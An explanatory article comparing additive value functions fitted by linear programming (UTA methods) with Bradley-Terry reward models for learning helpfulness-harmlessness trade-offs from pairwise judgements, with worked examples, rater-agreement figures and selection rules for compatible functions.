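# Additive value functions fitted by linear programming and Bradley-Terry reward models: what the additive form loses in trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness

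## Two ways to learn trade-offs from pairwise judgements

Part of training AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude is teaching them which answers people want. Developers mostly do this by having a human or AI rater compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. They use many thousands of these pairwise judgements to fit a value function, a rule that gives each response a number, with higher numbers for better responses. The rule can then score responses that no rater has seen.

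AI developers usually learn trade-offs from pairwise judgements with a Bradley-Terry reward model, a neural network that takes the text of a request and a response and outputs a single score. Decision analysis, the field that helps people choose among options such as suppliers or building sites, often uses an additive model instead. Its UTA methods (from the French *utilités additives*, additive utilities) score each option on a few named attributes, fit a curve for each attribute and add up the resulting values. Readers can see from the curves how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of another. A reward model doesn't show this, but it also doesn't assume that the attributes add up. That assumption matters most when attributes conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness often do.

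### Why developers ask for comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can produce a good one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as a core reason why comparisons work so well as training data. Statisticians had met the same problem in food testing. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recommends paired comparisons where no natural measuring scale exists, as with taste or smell, and where a judge tires after a few samples.

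Some developers ask for ratings instead, say from 1 to 5, but according to Lambert the common practice is to train on comparisons and keep any ratings as extra information. Comparison data carry little information. Even when raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, developers usually reduce the mark to a win or a loss before they fit a model. A win also doesn't mean that the response was good, because both responses may be wrong and the winner only less so.

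A single judgement therefore cannot show how much of one quality a rater would exchange for another. A rater who picks the riskier but more useful response shows only that the extra usefulness outweighed the extra risk in that pair. Any finer estimate requires many pairs and an assumption about how the judgements on them are related.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and a question about car thieves

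Helpfulness is roughly how well a response does what the user asked for, and harmlessness is how far it avoids causing or enabling harm. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) left the exact meaning of both terms largely to their raters and collected a separate set of judgements for each. For helpfulness, raters asked an assistant for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

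Models trained mainly on one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other kind. Guessing would get half the pairs right, so the features that made a response win on helpfulness must often have made it lose on harmlessness. Raters were deliberately provoking harm in one of the two datasets, so the conflict is probably sharper in this data than in everyday use. A model trained on both datasets learned to favour help when it was appropriate and a polite refusal when the request was harmful.

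Companies also state priorities in writing. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, Claude should be genuinely helpful and avoid harm, with avoiding harm taking higher priority when the two conflict. This ranking doesn't specify how much risk a given amount of help would justify.

Someone who asks which methods car thieves find most effective may want to protect their own car or steal one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's policy for this question, which allows the model to give only a broad overview of commonly known methods. Yuan and colleagues train models to choose among three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

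Three responses to the car question fit on a three-by-three grid of helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Helpfulness is 1 for a refusal, 2 for a partial answer and 3 for a full answer. Harmlessness is 1 for some risk, 2 for slight risk and 3 for no risk.

| | Helpfulness 1 | Helpfulness 2 | Helpfulness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness 3 | A | | |
| Harmlessness 2 | | B | |
| Harmlessness 1 | | | C |

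Response A (1,3) declines to answer. Response B (2,2) describes the common methods in general terms. Response C (3,1) explains them in enough detail for a reader to follow.

There is evidence for assigning B some risk. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models requests that could serve good or bad ends and had an AI rater score the answers for helpfulness and harm. High-level answers that stayed on the risky topic were often unsafe, because they could still expose mechanisms and weak points. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task were unsafe much less often. For the car question, that might mean concrete advice on securing a car, which could sit at (2,3). Such an answer is at least as good as A and B on both attributes and better on one, so choosing it over either involves no trade-off. Among A, B and C, every gain in helpfulness comes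 with some loss of harmlessness, and people can reasonably disagree about the order.

### What a sum of two curves can express

Write h for helpfulness and s for harmlessness. An additive value function has the form

U(h, s) = u(h) + v(s).

The terms u and v are marginal value functions, one for each attribute. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, require only that neither term falls as its attribute improves. Adding a constant to either term, or multiplying both by the same positive number, does not change the ranking of responses. Analysts therefore usually set each term to 0 at its attribute's worst level and make the two terms' values at the best levels add up to 1.

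Suppose a rater's terms are u(1) = 0, u(2) = 0.35, u(3) = 0.45 for helpfulness, and v(1) = 0, v(2) = 0.35, v(3) = 0.55 for harmlessness. Then

- U(A) = 0 + 0.55 = 0.55
- U(B) = 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70
- U(C) = 0.45 + 0 = 0.45

and the rater prefers B to A and A to C.

The trade-off rate is the amount of harmlessness the rater would give up for one more unit of helpfulness, starting from a given response. Moving from A to a partial answer adds 0.35. With straight lines between the levels, harmlessness can fall from 3 to about 1.57 before that gain is gone, so the rate at A is about 1.43 levels. Moving from B to a full answer adds 0.10, which offsets a fall of about 0.29 of a level, so this rater cares much more about getting some answer than about its completeness.

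So an additive function can have a trade-off rate that changes from response to response, unlike a weighted sum, which has a fixed weight for each attribute. Because B's scores are the average of A's and C's, a weighted sum has to place B exactly halfway between them, so it can't represent a rater who likes the partial answer best. This limitation comes from using linear terms, though people sometimes attribute it to additive functions in general. Curved terms remove it, as the example shows.

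Curves cannot represent interaction, where one attribute's effect depends on the level of another attribute or on the request. In the example, going from a refusal to a partial answer adds 0.35 whether the answer carries no risk or some risk. In symbols, U(2, s) − U(1, s) = u(2) − u(1) for every s. Greco and colleagues call this independence assumption rather strong, and say that analysts use the additive form anyway because it is intuitive and fairly easy to compute.

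OpenAI's training reward breaks the additive assumption. Yuan and colleagues score helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores. When safety is 0, the reward is 0 however helpful the response is, and when safety is 1, the reward equals the helpfulness score. No sum can rank responses this way, because the helpfulness term u would have to both stay constant and increase over the same range of helpfulness. The problem arises only when a score is zero. As long as both scores are above zero, the product h × s ranks responses in the same order as log h + log s, which is a sum.

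The right trade-off can also depend on the request. Two responses with the same h and s get the same U, whether the user asked about car thieves or about poisons. A reward model can score them differently because its score, r(x, y), depends on the full text of the request x and the response y, but it may not learn the difference correctly from the judgements it gets.

### Two traditions and four combinations

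UTA comes from French decision analysis. In *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making*, Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos (1982) took a person's ranking of some options and the options' scores on several criteria, then used linear programming to find additive functions that agree with the ranking as closely as possible. This reversed the usual procedure, in which analysts asked people for weights and derived a ranking from them. Analysts later applied UTA to business problems such as choosing shops for a product launch. The 2008 version by Greco and colleagues accepts separate pairwise judgements instead of a full ranking, so its input is closer to the data that AI developers collect.

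Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley-Terry model in 1952. In one of their examples, two judges compared the taste of roast pork from pigs on different diets. The model gives each item a positive number for its worth, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its worth divided by the pair's combined worth. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess in 1929, as Bradley acknowledges. Researchers training language models took up learning from human comparisons in 2019, and the approach became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as the most common kind of reward model.

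Each tradition combines a form for the value function with a rule for fitting it, but the two can be chosen independently. The form can be additive in scored attributes or an unrestricted function of the text. The fitting rule can be linear programming, which minimises the total slack (the amount by which the function violates the judgements), or logistic likelihood, which makes the observed judgements as probable as possible.

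| Form of the function | Linear programming | Logistic likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Additive in scored attributes | UTA | Bradley-Terry model with u(h) + v(s) as the score |
| Unrestricted over text | A free score for each response, chosen to minimise total slack | Bradley-Terry reward model |

The lower left cell is the least familiar. A linear program can give every response its own score and minimise total slack, but this yields no score for a new response. A neural network trained to minimise the same slack would score new responses. Training it would no longer be a linear program, though the penalty for violating a judgement would be the same.

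Statisticians have worked on models in the upper right cell for decades. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* describes a version by A. Springall in which the logarithm of an item's worth is a weighted sum of measured variables.

Comparing UTA with a reward model changes both the form of the value function and the fitting rule. If the reward model predicts new judgements better, the gain may come from dropping the sum or from the way logistic likelihood handles raters who contradict each other. Cells in the same row differ only in the fitting rule, while cells in the same column differ in both form and input, because the lower row drops the sum and replaces the two scores with the whole text. An unrestricted function of h and s alone would separate these two changes. Its advantage over the additive function is what the additive form loses, and any further advantage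 of the text-based model comes from information the two scores leave out.

Bradley reports a consumer test of eight coffees that shows a loss from the additive form alone. The coffees differed in brew strength, roast colour and brand, with two levels of each, and consumers judged each of the 28 pairs 26 times. The models with and without interactions between pairs of attributes both used logistic likelihood as the fitting rule. Adding the interactions improved the fit, and a gain that large would occur in fewer than two in a thousand such tests if the attributes' effects were additive.

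The raw counts suggest why. When two coffees differed in only one attribute, tasters favoured one level of it by 15 to 11. When the experimenters changed a second attribute in both cups, tasters favoured the other level by 17 to 9. Either count alone could be luck, but no additive function can match both majorities, however it is fitted.

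## Scoring responses for helpfulness and harmlessness

UTA can fit a value function only after someone has scored every response on every attribute. In business problems, an analyst can look up many of the scores, such as a shop's rent or floor area, but a human or AI rater has to judge how helpful an answer about car theft is. A rater must also score each new response before the fitted function can give it a value. A reward model needs only the text of the responses and the pairwise judgements.

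The number of calls to an AI rater grows with the number of attributes. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI raters compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. They asked about each attribute separately and showed each pair in both orders, which took 174 calls per pair for each rater, or 182.7 million in total. Helpfulness and harmlessness alone would take four calls per pair for each rater. The greater difficulty is that an analyst has to name the right attributes in advance, and that errors in the scores directly affect the fitted trade-off rates.

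### Comparisons, ratings and rubrics

Raters can compare two responses on one attribute at a time. A comparison on helpfulness shows which response the rater finds more helpful, but not by how much. With enough comparisons, analysts can estimate scores by fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model for each attribute, as Dai, Pan and colleagues did in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Neural networks then compute the attribute scores from the text, so the scores are hard to interpret even though the additive function that combines them is simple.

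Ratings give levels directly. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), human raters rated harm on a five-point scale with a written description of each level, from no harm to severe and possibly irreversible harm. They also flagged outright refusals among the responses they rated harmless. The flag is useful because a refusal and a safe, full answer can get the same harm rating.

Ratings often bunch at one end of the scale. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (2026), human raters gave nine language models an average of 4.89 out of 5 for safety and 4.06 for helpfulness. If almost every response has the top harmlessness score, collecting more pairwise judgements will not show how much a loss of harmlessness matters. Data for fitting a trade-off must include risky responses, and one advantage of Bai and colleagues' data is that it includes deliberately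 provoked ones.

Raters also differ in what they see as harmful. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people's harm ratings depended on their demographic and psychological traits as well as on the request. An analyst who combines one person's scores with another's pairwise judgements may therefore mistake a disagreement about how large a risk is for one about how much risk is acceptable.

AI raters are cheaper than human raters, and a developer can give them a rubric, a written description of what each score means. Their helpfulness judgements match human ones moderately well. For *SHARD* (2026), three people compared responses to each of 50 requests, and an AI rater agreed with the majority on helpfulness in 76% of cases. The three people agreed with each other only moderately, with a κ of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

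If one AI rater scores every response, a constant error does little damage because it only shifts the attribute's curve sideways. For example, in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), four AI raters scored helpfulness about 0.4 points higher than humans did on a scale of 1 to 5. Random error is worse because it puts some responses at the wrong level, which tends to flatten the curve and make the attribute look less important than it is. The same AI raters showed little bias on safety but poor reliability, which would flatten the harmlessness curve in particular. Their reliability may have been poor partly because nearly all the responses were safe, so the differences in scores were mostly noise.

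AI raters can also react to style. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) added apologies, citations or friendly closing offers to responses, or made them wordier, and found that these changes could alter AI raters' safety judgements. A refusal that opens with an apology might get a higher harmlessness score than an equally safe one that doesn't.

### Do raters agree more about single attributes?

Dai and colleagues compared separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness with single overall judgements. In the separate scheme, raters checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe. They then chose the more helpful response in each pair and, separately, the more harmless one. In the other scheme, raters gave one overall judgement per pair.

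| Judgement | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness, judged separately | 69.00% |
| Safety, judged separately | 66.53% |
| One overall judgement | 61.65% |

The researchers also checked a tenth of the work themselves. They approved at least 90% of the separate judgements, but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

This is a good reason to collect attribute judgements separately. Raters plausibly see the same qualities and weigh them differently, but the figures don't establish that. Raters with identical priorities can also disagree when one response is more helpful and the other is safer, because the two may be almost level overall and small lapses of attention then decide the result. The figures also don't show whether the attributes combine additively, since raters could agree perfectly on both attributes and still combine them with an interaction.

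Raters at first had trouble judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which Dai and colleagues call "artificially decoupled" dimensions, so the researchers wrote a guide on how to tell them apart. They also kept only the 70 of about 200 candidates whose answers matched the researchers' own at least 90% of the time. The guide may have helped the separate judgements more than the overall ones, and raters with less preparation might show a smaller gap.

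Cao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that people can see the same qualities and still choose differently. Seven human raters agreed on 92.3% of attribute comparisons but on only 62.1% of overall judgements. The researchers had picked 21 of the 23 cases because AI raters disagreed about them, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pairs. Pairs of AI raters that preferred different responses also agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, counting only those on which each rater gave the same answer whichever response came first.

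That average combines attributes with very different agreement rates. When AI raters preferred different responses, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. Helpfulness depends heavily on accuracy, so it may be harder to score than harmlessness. This may not hold for people, since Dai and colleagues' human raters agreed slightly more on helpfulness than on safety.

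### A dataset with both kinds of judgement

To estimate a trade-off rate, an analyst needs attribute scores and overall judgements for the same responses. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) describe data of this kind in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. They assembled 44,600 requests, most of them designed to invite harmful answers, and used small Llama language models to produce 265,000 question-answer pairs. Raters then made 166,800 pairwise judgements, some on helpfulness and harmlessness separately and some overall. The overall judgements fill 81,100 rows of the public dataset, also called *PKU-SafeRLHF* (PKU-Alignment, 2024).

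Each question-answer pair is labeled safe or unsafe. Unsafe pairs also have one or more of 19 harm categories and a severity level. People can deal with minor harm themselves, moderate harm requires the authorities or professionals, and severe harm requires national or international resources. Together with "safe", the severity levels make a four-level harmlessness scale that UTA could use directly. Helpfulness has only comparisons, so an analyst would have to obtain helpfulness scores in another way. The analyst could then use the shared pairs to test whether an interaction between helpfulness and harmlessness improves predictions.

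The human judgements are not fully independent of AI, because raters saw labels and analysis suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, before giving their own. GPT-4 also did the first quality check. Raters and GPT-4 agreed 82.3% of the time, but some of that agreement may come from raters accepting the suggestions.

Ji and colleagues' instructions define helpfulness first by accuracy, then by the amount of relevant information, conciseness and how well the response follows the request. Safety is meant to be independent of all these. If two answers explain equally well how to steal corporate secrets, the shorter one counts as more helpful, however harmful both are. A refusal with an explanation also counts as more informative than a bare refusal. In an example about a request for ways to hurt people with sulfuric acid, a refusal that adds first-aid advice ranks above one that only declines.

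### When one score contains part of the other

Raters don't always judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how to pay through an intermediary, while the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. Raters marked the second as both safer and more helpful, although the first does more of what the user asked. They may have considered what was good for the user, or their disapproval may have influenced their judgement of helpfulness. In another example, both responses describe ways to hack a government database, and raters found one more helpful and the other safer.

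On the three-by-three grid, a strong overlap of this kind would move response C, the full explanation of car theft, from (3,1) to (1,1). The refusal A, at (1,3), would then be at least as good on both attributes. An additive function whose terms never decrease as the scores rise could not rank C above A, even for a rater who prefers C. This error in the scores would look like a failure of the additive form.

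A milder overlap can leave every ranking intact and still distort the trade-off rate. Suppose a rater's values are h + 2s, so that one level of helpfulness is worth half a level of harmlessness. Whoever scores the responses takes off half a level of helpfulness for each level of harmlessness lost, and records

h′ = h − 0.5(3 − s).

Rewriting the rater's values in terms of the recorded score gives

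h + 2s = h′ + 1.5s + 1.5.

The fitted trade-off rate is now 1/1.5, or about 0.67 of a level instead of 0.5. The helpfulness score now includes part of the penalty for harm, which makes the rater look more tolerant of risk. New judgements would not reveal the mistake if the same people also scored the new responses, because both formulas would rank those responses identically.

A careful rubric can reduce the overlap. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses one which states that a response can be helpful while containing harmful content, and harmless without being helpful. It also counts misleading content as a loss of harmlessness, whereas Ji and colleagues count accuracy towards helpfulness. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) has AI raters give a single score for "helpful and honest". A polite but false answer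 would therefore lose points on different attributes under different rubrics, so trade-off rates fitted to their scores would not be comparable.

Some scoring schemes set the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness before any model is fitted. Under the rubric in *Pragma-VL* (2026), an AI rater scores both attributes from −2 to 2 and then chooses a weighting to suit the type of request. An analyst who fitted a value function to the resulting overall scores would mostly recover the rater's weights and learn little about what users want.

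The wording of a single attribute can have the same effect. If helpfulness means "as much help as is appropriate", a rater who thinks the car question deserves a refusal can give A the top score on both attributes. The conflict then disappears from the data, although people still disagree about whether to answer.

### What happens when nobody scores length

People also respond to qualities that nobody asked them about. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied this with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first stated how much seven attributes, including helpfulness and safety, mattered to them. They then held several conversations. In each one, up to four language models answered the same opening request, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

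Chen and colleagues measured twelve features in the text of 29,347 answers. Seven stood in for the attributes in the survey, and five were features the survey had left out. They compared answers to the same request, holding constant the other features, the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position on the screen. The table gives the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each of four features.

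| Feature | In the survey? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the request | As a stand-in for helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Cautionary phrases | As a stand-in for safety | +0.05 |
| Refusal or "as an AI" language | No | −2.14 |

The count of cautionary phrases is a crude measure of safety and was almost unrelated to how safe participants found the answers, so the results don't show that people care about length and not about safety. Participants also saw longer answers as more factual and informative, so a good helpfulness score would probably account for some of the effect of length.

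The weights estimated from first turns carried over only weakly to later turns, in which participants compared two answers from the same language model. They correctly predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of 17,908 such pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This was a hard test, because two answers from one model are likely to be similar. On first-turn pairs from people left out of the fitting, a related model that also accounted for which language model wrote each answer was correct 65.8% of the time.

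If length matters to raters in its own right and nobody scores it, the fitted function credits its effect to whichever scored attributes go with it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Suppose a rater's values are

U = h + 2s + 0.5ℓ,

where ℓ is length in hundreds of words. At a fixed length, this rater would give up half a level of harmlessness for one more level of helpfulness. Now suppose that in the data every refusal has 100 words, every partial answer 200 and every full answer 300, so that ℓ = h. The rater's judgements then fit

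U = 1.5h + 2s

perfectly, and the trade-off rate appears to be 0.75. Switching between linear programming and logistic likelihood would not help, because the data contain nothing that separates length from helpfulness.

The mistake matters when a response breaks the pattern. Suppose a 200-word refusal with an explanation scores 1 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and a 100-word full answer with slight risk scores 3 and 2. The rater prefers the refusal, valuing it at 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 and the answer at 3 + 4 + 0.5 = 7.5. The fitted function ranks the answer higher, with 8.5 against 7.5 for the refusal.

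Length and helpfulness are less strongly correlated in real data, so the error is smaller. The error can also reverse if safer responses tend to be longer because they carry more warnings. The model then assigns some of the value of length to harmlessness, which can make the rater look more cautious than they are.

A reward model can learn to use length from the text, which may keep its predictions accurate when length affects preferences. With UTA, an analyst can count the words and add a third curve for length, provided that the data include some short full answers and some long refusals. Adding a curve for the tone of a refusal would require another round of rating, and the analyst can't add an attribute they haven't thought of.

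## Fitting an additive value function by linear programming

Once a rater has scored the responses, an analyst can look for marginal value functions that reproduce the pairwise judgements. UTA does this with a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of unknown numbers while keeping other weighted sums of them within fixed limits. Standard software solves such problems quickly and can prove that no better solution exists. Siskos (1983), in *Application de la méthode UTA I à un problème de sélection*, calls this guarantee UTA's main advantage over the statistical methods of the time, which could stop before reaching the best solution.

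### From judgements to inequalities

The analyst first chooses breakpoints on each attribute's scale. On the three-by-three grid these can be the levels 1, 2 and 3. The unknowns are the values at the breakpoints, u(1), u(2), u(3) and v(1), v(2), v(3). Between two neighbouring breakpoints p and q, the curve is a straight line:

u(h) = u(p) + (h − p)/(q − p) × [u(q) − u(p)].

For example, u(2.4) = 0.6u(2) + 0.4u(3). The weights 0.6 and 0.4 follow from the known score 2.4, so the value of any response is a weighted sum of the unknowns with known weights, and linear programming can fit curves that bend.

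Each judgement then becomes an inequality. If the rater prefers response a to response b, the analyst requires U(a) − U(b) ≥ ε, where ε is a small positive number. Without this minimum gap, a tie would count as reproducing a preference. But too large a gap limits how many responses the function can put in strict order. Values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.05 allows at most 21. Siskos tried several values of ε for a ranking of 50 shops and kept 0.005, which matched the ranking best.

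The remaining conditions keep the curves from falling and scale the total value from 0 to 1, as is usual. On the grid, u(3) is then the weight of helpfulness, which is the share of the total value gained by going from a refusal to a full answer.

Some sets of judgements have no function that reproduces them all, so the analyst gives every judgement j a slack σⱼ and minimises the total. The full program is:

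Minimise σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ, subject to

- U(aⱼ) − U(bⱼ) + σⱼ ≥ ε for each judgement j that aⱼ is better than bⱼ
- u(1) ≤ u(2) ≤ u(3) and v(1) ≤ v(2) ≤ v(3)
- u(1) = v(1) = 0
- u(3) + v(3) = 1
- σⱼ ≥ 0 for each judgement j.

The original UTA, from 1982, attached slack to responses instead. *UTA Methods & Applications* (Siskos, 2018) explains that this slack could only raise a response's value, and that a 1985 version called UTASTAR added a second slack that could lower it. Siskos also describes the variant with slack on judgements, in which the analyst can give more weight to judgements that the rater is sure of.

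Slack on a response acts as a correction to its value, so it helps to repair every judgement about that response, whereas slack on a judgement repairs only that comparison. The total slack is the same either way when each response appears in only one pair. Below, slack always means slack on a judgement.

### Three judgements and many functions

Suppose a rater compares the three answers to the question about car thieves and prefers B (2,2) to A (1,3), B to C (3,1) and A to C. With ε = 0.05, these judgements become

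- u(2) + v(2) ≥ v(3) + 0.05
- u(2) + v(2) ≥ u(3) + 0.05
- v(3) ≥ u(3) + 0.05.

One solution with no slack is u = (0, 0.30, 0.45) and v = (0, 0.30, 0.55), which gives A a value of 0.55, B 0.60 and C 0.45.

Many other functions also need no slack. Since v(3) = 1 − u(3), the preference for A over C requires 1 − u(3) ≥ u(3) + 0.05, so the weight of helpfulness, u(3), is at most 0.475. Because v(2) can't exceed v(3), B can score at least 0.05 higher than A only if u(2) is at least 0.05. Since u(3) is at least as large as u(2), the weight can lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.475.

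| Compatible function | u | v | Trade-off rate at A | Trade-off rate at B | Average over the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest weight | 0, 0.05, 0.05 | 0, 0.95, 0.95 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Solution above | 0, 0.30, 0.45 | 0, 0.30, 0.55 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Highest weight | 0, 0.475, 0.475 | 0, 0.525, 0.525 | 1.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

The last column is u(3)/v(3), the average number of harmlessness levels that one level of helpfulness is worth, and it differs 17-fold between the two ends. The rate at A varies less, because the choice of B over A already shows that the rater would give up more than one level there, and the rater can give up at most two. Even at the highest weight, the rate at A isn't fixed, since other functions with the same weight put it as low as 1.10.

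The rater from the earlier example, with u = (0, 0.35, 0.45) and v = (0, 0.35, 0.55), would give the same three judgements. An analyst with only these judgements could not distinguish that rater from one who cares almost exclusively about harmlessness.

This doesn't matter if the analyst only wants to rank A, B and C, since all compatible functions agree on their order. But Beuthe and Scannella (1996) point out in *Applications comparées des méthodes d'analyse multicritère UTA* that different compatible functions may rank new items differently. This problem is serious for AI developers, who fit value functions mainly to score new responses.

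### Ways to pick one function

The traditional remedy is post-optimality analysis. The analyst holds total slack at or slightly above its minimum, finds a function for each attribute that gives that attribute its largest possible weight, and averages these functions. The average is also compatible, because any weighted average of functions that satisfy the inequalities satisfies them too.

Averaging can change the weights a lot. Siskos's 2018 lecture has an example in which a traveller ranks a train, two metro routes, a bus and a taxi by price, time and comfort. The first solution gives these attributes weights of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. After averaging, the weights are 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15, so time now has more weight than comfort, although the traveller's ranking of the five options is the same.

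Beuthe and Scannella prefer the function that makes the smallest gap between ranked items as large as possible. They tested this rule on Belgian road projects, using known value functions in place of a decision-maker so they could check the result. The rule sharply reduced the set of solutions and seemed to give more accurate estimates.

On the grid it selects exactly one function, u = (0, 1/3, 1/3) and v = (0, 2/3, 2/3). This function assigns no value to completing a partial answer or to removing the last slight risk. The three judgements are consistent with this but are not evidence for it.

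Other analysts choose the simplest curves. In *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025) penalise changes of slope and the number of attributes in the function. They argue that a simpler function should predict new judgements better. Dropping attributes makes sense when raters have scored dozens of them, as in the 87-attribute study by Cao and colleagues, but it is of little use when the only two are helpfulness and harmlessness.

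The slope penalty affects the grid. If the analyst requires zero slack, the curves that bend least give helpfulness a weight of 0.475.

| Rule for choosing a function | Weight of helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Average of the two extreme functions | 0.26 |
| Largest possible smallest gap | 0.33 |
| Least change of slope | 0.475 |

The rater in the earlier example had a weight of 0.45, so the last rule happens to come closest. It would be the furthest off for a rater who gave the same judgements but cared more about harmlessness. With so few judgements, the fitted trade-off rate depends mostly on the analyst's selection rule.

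Sobrie, Gillis and colleagues (2016), in *UTA-poly and UTA-splines*, object that piecewise-linear curves change slope abruptly at breakpoints the analyst chose in advance. The trade-off rate then jumps at a breakpoint for no reason the rater would recognise. They instead fit polynomials, or several polynomials joined smoothly, and keep the curves from falling by using semidefinite programming, which is more general than linear programming. Smoothness makes no difference if harmlessness has only three possible scores, because no response lies between them, but it could matter for scores averaged over several raters.

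### Working with every compatible function

The UTA-GMS method of Greco and colleagues considers all compatible value functions instead of choosing one. For any two responses a and b, the analyst solves one linear program for the smallest value of U(a) − U(b) across these functions and another for the largest. If the smallest difference is at least 0, a is necessarily at least as good as b. If only the largest difference is at least 0, a is possibly, but not necessarily, at least as good as b. Greco and colleagues also drop the preset breakpoints and give every level that occurs in the data its own value, which makes no difference on the grid.

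Nine pairs of responses on the grid involve a trade-off, with one response more helpful and the other more harmless. The rater has judged three of them. For the other six, the programs give these results:

| Difference in value | Smallest | Largest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3) minus (2,1) | 0.05 | 0.90 | (1,3) necessarily better |
| (3,2) minus (1,3) | 0.05 | 0.475 | (3,2) necessarily better |
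| (2,3) minus (3,1) | 0.10 | 0.95 | (2,3) necessarily better |
| (1,2) minus (2,1) | −0.375 | 0.90 | Open |
| (1,2) minus (3,1) | −0.375 | 0.90 | Open |
| (2,3) minus (3,2) | −0.425 | 0.425 | Open |

The three settled pairs don't depend on additivity. For instance, (3,2) is more helpful than B and equally harmless, and the rater prefers B to A, so any sensible value function ranks (3,2) above A. The three judgements leave the last row completely open. It is a choice developers often face, between a partial answer with no risk and a full answer with slight risk.

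UTA-GMS can also help an analyst choose the next question. Suppose the rater compares (1,2), a refusal that still carries slight risk, with C. If the rater prefers C, the weight of helpfulness must lie between 0.37 and 0.475. If the rater prefers the refusal, the range stays as wide as before.

A range of possible answers reflects what the judgements leave open, but it is hard to act on. Brunelli, Liang and Rezaei (2024) note in *Best-Worst Disaggregation* that it can feel abstract to people who want a single recommendation. A developer training a model has the same difficulty, because training needs one score per response even where the judgements don't determine one.

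### Questions about strength of preference

The set of compatible functions shrinks faster if raters also say how strong their preferences are. *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder* (Figueira, Greco and Slowinski, 2007) presents a method called GRIP that also accepts comparisons of preference strength. A rater can state, for example, that one response beats a second by at least as much as a third beats a fourth, either overall or on a single attribute. Each statement adds a linear inequality, so the problem remains a linear program.

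Suppose the rater prefers B to A at least as strongly as A to C. Then U(B) − U(A) ≥ U(A) − U(C), which on the grid means

u(2) + v(2) + u(3) ≥ 2v(3).

Since u(2) is at most u(3) and v(2) is at most v(3), this requires 2u(3) ≥ v(3), so the weight of helpfulness must be at least 1/3. This one statement narrows the range from 0.05–0.475 to 0.33–0.475. The opposite statement, that A beats C by at least as much as B beats A, would leave the range unchanged.

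GRIP could use the eight-point preference ratings that developers usually discard, as long as a rater's "strongly prefer" means about the same thing from one pair to the next.

Brunelli and colleagues try to make such answers more reliable. In their method, a person picks the best and worst of a small set of options, then gives numbers for how strongly the best beats each of the others and how strongly each beats the worst. The analyst checks whether the numbers are consistent, asks the person to revise them if necessary, and then fits a function by linear programming. This suits one expert with time to reconsider, but it would be harder to do with thousands of raters who each see a few pairs.

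Questions about indifference are even more informative, because a rater who can name the harmlessness level at which a partial answer is exactly as good as A gives the trade-off rate at A directly. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) proves that a finite number of such questions can identify two people's functions, even when the answers don't show who gave them. These questions are hard to use with AI responses, because nobody can easily write an answer with a harmlessness of exactly 1.57.

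Bayesian methods assign probabilities to value functions instead of treating all compatible ones alike. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) also uses how long people take to decide and where they look. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) combines the approach with questions asked in sequence. When there are few judgements, the probabilities still depend heavily on the analyst's initial assumptions.

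### What a positive minimum slack means

If the minimum total slack is above zero, no function that the program allows reproduces every judgement with the required gap. The choice of breakpoints may be the cause, so a positive minimum doesn't by itself show that the rater was inconsistent or that the preferences aren't additive.

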